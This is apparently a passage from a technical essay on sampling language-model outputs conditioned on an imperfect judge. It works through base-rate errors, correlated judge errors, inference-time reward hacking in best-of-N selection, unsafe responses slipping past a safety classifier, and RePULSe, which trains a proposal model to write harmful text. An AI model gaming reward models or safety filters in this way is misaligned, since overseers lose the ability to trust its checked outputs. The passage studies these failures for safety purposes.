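Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the base model's completions has some property, such as giving usable instructions for a crime, and the judge passes 99% of these completions and 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 completions, 100 have the property and 99 of those pass, along with 999 of the other 99,900. So 99 of the 1,098 passes, or 9%, have the property. Exact samples from the posterior conditioned on a pass would therefore be judge errors 91% of the time, and using more particles or a better twist would not change this.

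In general, if a share b of completions has the property, and the judge passes a share a of these and a share f of the others, the share of passes with the property is

ba / (ba + (1 − b)f)

A judge's accuracy on a test set can hide the problem, because half the texts in a test set may have the property. When b = 0.5, 99% of this judge's passes are correct, but when b = 0.01, only half are. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) describes the same weakness in unit tests and language-model judges, which pass some incorrect solutions. If a user keeps sampling until a solution passes, that solution is more likely to be wrong on harder problems, because correct solutions are rarer.

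The judge's errors also affect training and estimation. Nine in ten positive samples for contrastive twist learning would be false passes, so the twist would mostly learn to predict false passes. Z is 1.1%, eleven times the true rate of the property. If we know the judge's error rates, we can recover the true rate as b = (Z − f)/(a − f), but the result is sensitive to small errors in f. Assuming that f is 0.9% when it is 1% doubles the estimate.

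The samples can still save work for a reader who checks them, because one in every 11 posterior samples would have the property, compared with one in every 1,000 ordinary completions.

### Adding a second judge

We can require each completion to pass two judges. If the second judge has the same error rates as the first and their errors are independent, only 1 in 10,000 completions without the property passes both. The share of posterior samples with the property then rises from 9% to 91%. Sampling becomes harder, since Z falls from 1.1% to 0.11%.

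The independence of the two judges' errors matters a great deal. If they have correlation ρ, a completion that the first judge wrongly passes also passes the second with probability f + ρ(1 − f). The table assumes the same correlation for wrongly failed completions.

| Correlation of errors | Chance that the second judge repeats a false pass | Posterior samples with the property |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 91% |
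| 0.07 | 8% | 55% |
| 0.21 | 22% | 31% |
| 0.56 | 56% | 15% |
| 1 | 100% | 9% |

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) is the source of the three middle correlations, which were measured on language models choosing the better of two responses. Ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompt styles each, had an average error correlation of 0.21. By the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is their average error correlation, they provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91–93% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The correlation between frontier and open-weight judges was 0.07, but the open-weight judges in that comparison were right about two thirds of the time, so adding one would not give the 55% in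 the table. Correlations may also differ for yes-or-no verdicts on a rare property.

Choosing judges from different companies did not help much. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models, but could not identify the cause. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in multiple-choice tests. When two of its 71 models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different developers. When some of the models judged the others, they overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. A judge related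 to the base model may therefore accept more of that model's mistakes than tests on other texts suggest.

A different kind of model may not make independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with cheaper, faster decision models. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

### Threshold, probability or power

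Many judges return a probability j(s) instead of a plain pass or fail. Zhao and colleagues used three forms of φ for their toxic stories: a threshold, the probability itself, and its tenth power. These forms respond differently to judge errors.

To compare them, suppose again that 0.1% of completions have the property and the judge gives these a probability of 0.9. Another 0.01% are look-alikes, which lack the property but get 0.99 because of a flaw in the judge. All other completions get 0.01.

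| Judge's function φ | With the property | Ordinary | Look-alikes | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 8% | 91% | 1% | 0.3 |
| Third power | 88% | 0.1% | 12% | 6.8 |
| Tenth power | 79% | 0% | 21% | 6.9 |
| Fiftieth power | 8% | 0% | 92% | 8.8 |
| Threshold at 0.5 | 91% | 0% | 9% | 6.8 |
| Threshold at 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 9.2 |

Weighting completions by the judge's probability j keeps the posterior closest to the base model, but ordinary completions dominate because there are so many of them. A threshold removes them and preserves the proportions of everything above it, so the ratio of look-alikes to real cases is no higher than in the base model. But the threshold has to be well placed, since a cutoff of 0.95 leaves only look-alikes. Raising j to a power gradually reduces the weight of low-scoring completions and favors the highest scores, which here go to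 the judge's confident errors. This corresponds to KL-regularized reinforcement learning with log j as the reward.

If the judge were calibrated, so that 90% of the completions it scored at 0.9 had the property, stricter settings would always help. At least 99% of the completions above a threshold of 0.99 would have the property, so the judge could not have the look-alikes in the example. The share of correct samples under φ = j would equal the average j in the posterior.

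### Searching for the highest score

In the table, the share of correct samples rises with the power and then falls. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) study this pattern in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, for samplers that use an imperfect reward model to choose among several responses. They prove that for a broad class of methods, including best-of-K, as selection becomes stronger, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. When it rises and then falls, they call the peak the hacking threshold.

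For a target proportional to p(s) exp(λr(s)), the expected true reward peaks at the λ where the reward model's score r and the true reward have zero covariance under the target. In the example, where the score is log j, raising the power helps as long as completions with the property score higher on average than the rest of the current samples, and the peak is near the third power. Finding the peak requires true rewards for a set of samples. Khalaf and colleagues propose a one-time calibration, in which a language-model judge or a more powerful but expensive reward model could supply those rewards.

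In one of their experiments, the reward model was correct except for its top-scoring responses, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. Even when this affected only the top 5% of 60,000 responses, a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-K once there were around 50 or more candidates. In another experiment, they trained small reward models on labels from a larger one. Some of these models were misleading from the start, and in those cases using the base model with no selection worked best.

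Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far best-of-K falls short of a good response when the reward model has mean squared error ε² on responses from the base model. One term in the bound shrinks as the number of candidates K grows, because the candidates are more likely to include a good response. Another term, proportional to √(Kε²), grows because the candidates are also more likely to include one that the reward model badly overrates. The paper also gives examples where the actual loss grows at about this rate.

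The test used 8,192 answers per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, choosing the answer that a weak reward model scored highest lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model. With a stronger reward model, it raised accuracy by 13.1%. A method that limits how far the selection can move from the base model raised accuracy by 0.9% with the weak reward model and 12.4% with the strong one, so it improved on choosing the highest-scored answer only when the reward model was weak.

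Exact posterior sampling does not search for high scores in this way. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, separate the two sources of error. Contamination is the share of unsafe responses among those that pass a safety filter, and amplification is the increase in that share when a reward model then selects the highest-scoring response. They generated 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 adversarial prompts and filtered them with the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. They used a second classifier as the reference for which responses were unsafe.

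With one response per prompt, 9.1% of the responses that passed the filter were unsafe. This contamination involves no selection among responses, and an exact posterior sampler would have it too. Picking the highest-scoring of 256 responses raised the unsafe share to 13.4% with one reward model but lowered it to 6.8% with another. Particle methods that return the highest-scoring solution, such as those in the mathematics experiments, also select by score and can amplify judge errors in the same way.

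### Does staying close to the base model limit the harm?

A common reply is that the posterior cannot exploit the judge very much because it stays as close to the base model as a guaranteed pass allows. This is correct for rare errors. The posterior multiplies the probability of any completion by at most 1/Z, which is 91 in the base-rate case. If one in a million base-model completions is a strange type of text that the judge wrongly passes, at most 91 in a million posterior samples are of that type. Picking the highest-scoring of a million base-model completions would return such a text 63% of the time if the judge scored it above everything else.

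But errors are not rare in the base-rate case. The judge wrongly passes about 1% of all completions, and conditioning on a pass multiplies that share by 1/Z = 91, so these errors make up 91% of the posterior. A bound used by Huang and colleagues shows the same problem. For a sampler q and base model p, the average error is at most √(Cε²), where C is the average of q(s)/p(s) over the sampler's own texts and ε² is the judge's error rate on the base model's completions. Here C is 1/Z = 91 and ε² is about 0.01, which gives a bound of 95%, compared with the actual rate of 91%. For a verdict with Z = 0.5, the same judge could be wrong on at most 14% of the samples. Staying close to the base model therefore gives useful protection only when Z is much larger than the judge's error rate, which is seldom true of rare outcomes.

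Moving even closer to the base model does not help. With a finite reward for passing, some sampled completions would fail, and still only 9% of the passing ones would have the property. If 90% passed, the share of all completions with the property would fall to 8%.

Wachi and colleagues prove a related limit for any sampler whose outputs all pass. If κ is the share of false passes in the posterior, the sampler's share differs from κ by at most √(χ²κ(1 − κ)), where χ² is its chi-squared divergence from the posterior. With κ = 0.91 and a divergence of 0.1, at least 82% of the samples are false passes. Lowering that share to 10% would require a divergence of at least 8. Staying close to the posterior therefore limits how much a sampler can lower the share of false passes, as well as how much it can raise it. In their experiment with the better reward model, the method that stayed close to the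 posterior returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for unrestricted selection.

### Training a model to avoid bad outputs

Conditioned samples can also help make a model safer. Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model produces it, which happens less often as training succeeds. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) introduces RePULSe, a method that deliberately searches for these outputs.

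RePULSe trains two models together. One is the model p_θ that is supposed to become safer. The other is a proposal q that learns to write texts with a low reward. The target for q is

σ_θ(s) ∝ p_θ(s) exp(−βr(s))

The target changes with p_θ, so it favors bad outputs that the current model is still likely to write. A variant of contrastive twist learning trains q toward this target, because minimizing forward KL should make q cover many kinds of bad output. Importance weights then correct the finished texts, without resampling along the way. Each update of p_θ combines two directions:

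(direction that raises the average reward) − α × (average of ∇log p_θ(s) under σ_θ)

The second term makes the low-reward texts less likely, and α sets its strength. Zhao and colleagues also briefly tried a target that includes only texts below a reward threshold. It performed worse, possibly because q can't learn from a batch with no text below the threshold.

They first tested RePULSe on DistilGPT2, a small early model, which had to add two tokens to "This man is a". Because the outputs were so short, they could calculate the total probability of words on a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first and then barely at all, while RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level with almost the same average reward.

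Two larger tests used SmolLM-135M-Instruct with up to 20 tokens and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with up to 100, on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. All methods drew the same number of samples, so RePULSe made only half as many updates to p_θ. It still gave a better trade-off between average performance and the frequency of bad outputs, though for the smaller model only where bad outputs were already rare. It also seemed to make the models more resistant to an automated attack that adds a harmful suffix to the prompt, but this test covered only ten prompts. When a weaker KL penalty made training converge more slowly, RePULSe did worse than standard methods that had made twice as many updates. RePULSe also trains a proposal model to write harmful text, and a capable version would be dangerous if it leaked.

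Judge errors affect training differently from sampling. If the reward model gives a harmless text a low score, q learns to produce it and training makes it less likely. At the proportions in the base-rate case, 91% of this training would be applied to harmless texts. Scattered errors may do little damage, because the model has many other harmless replies. But if the errors are concentrated on one subject, such as medical questions, the model could lose the ability to answer them. If the reward model gives a harmful text a high score, q rarely produces it, and the other half of the update may make it more likely.

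In the two larger tests, the same reward model guided training and identified bad outputs, so neither kind of error would show up in the results. After reading examples, Zhao and colleagues set low thresholds for counting an output as bad, to avoid counting nonsense or irrelevant text. But the thresholds applied only to the evaluation, and the exponential training target still gave such text extra weight. The DistilGPT2 experiment is stronger evidence because a toxicity classifier supplied the reward and a separate word list measured the result.
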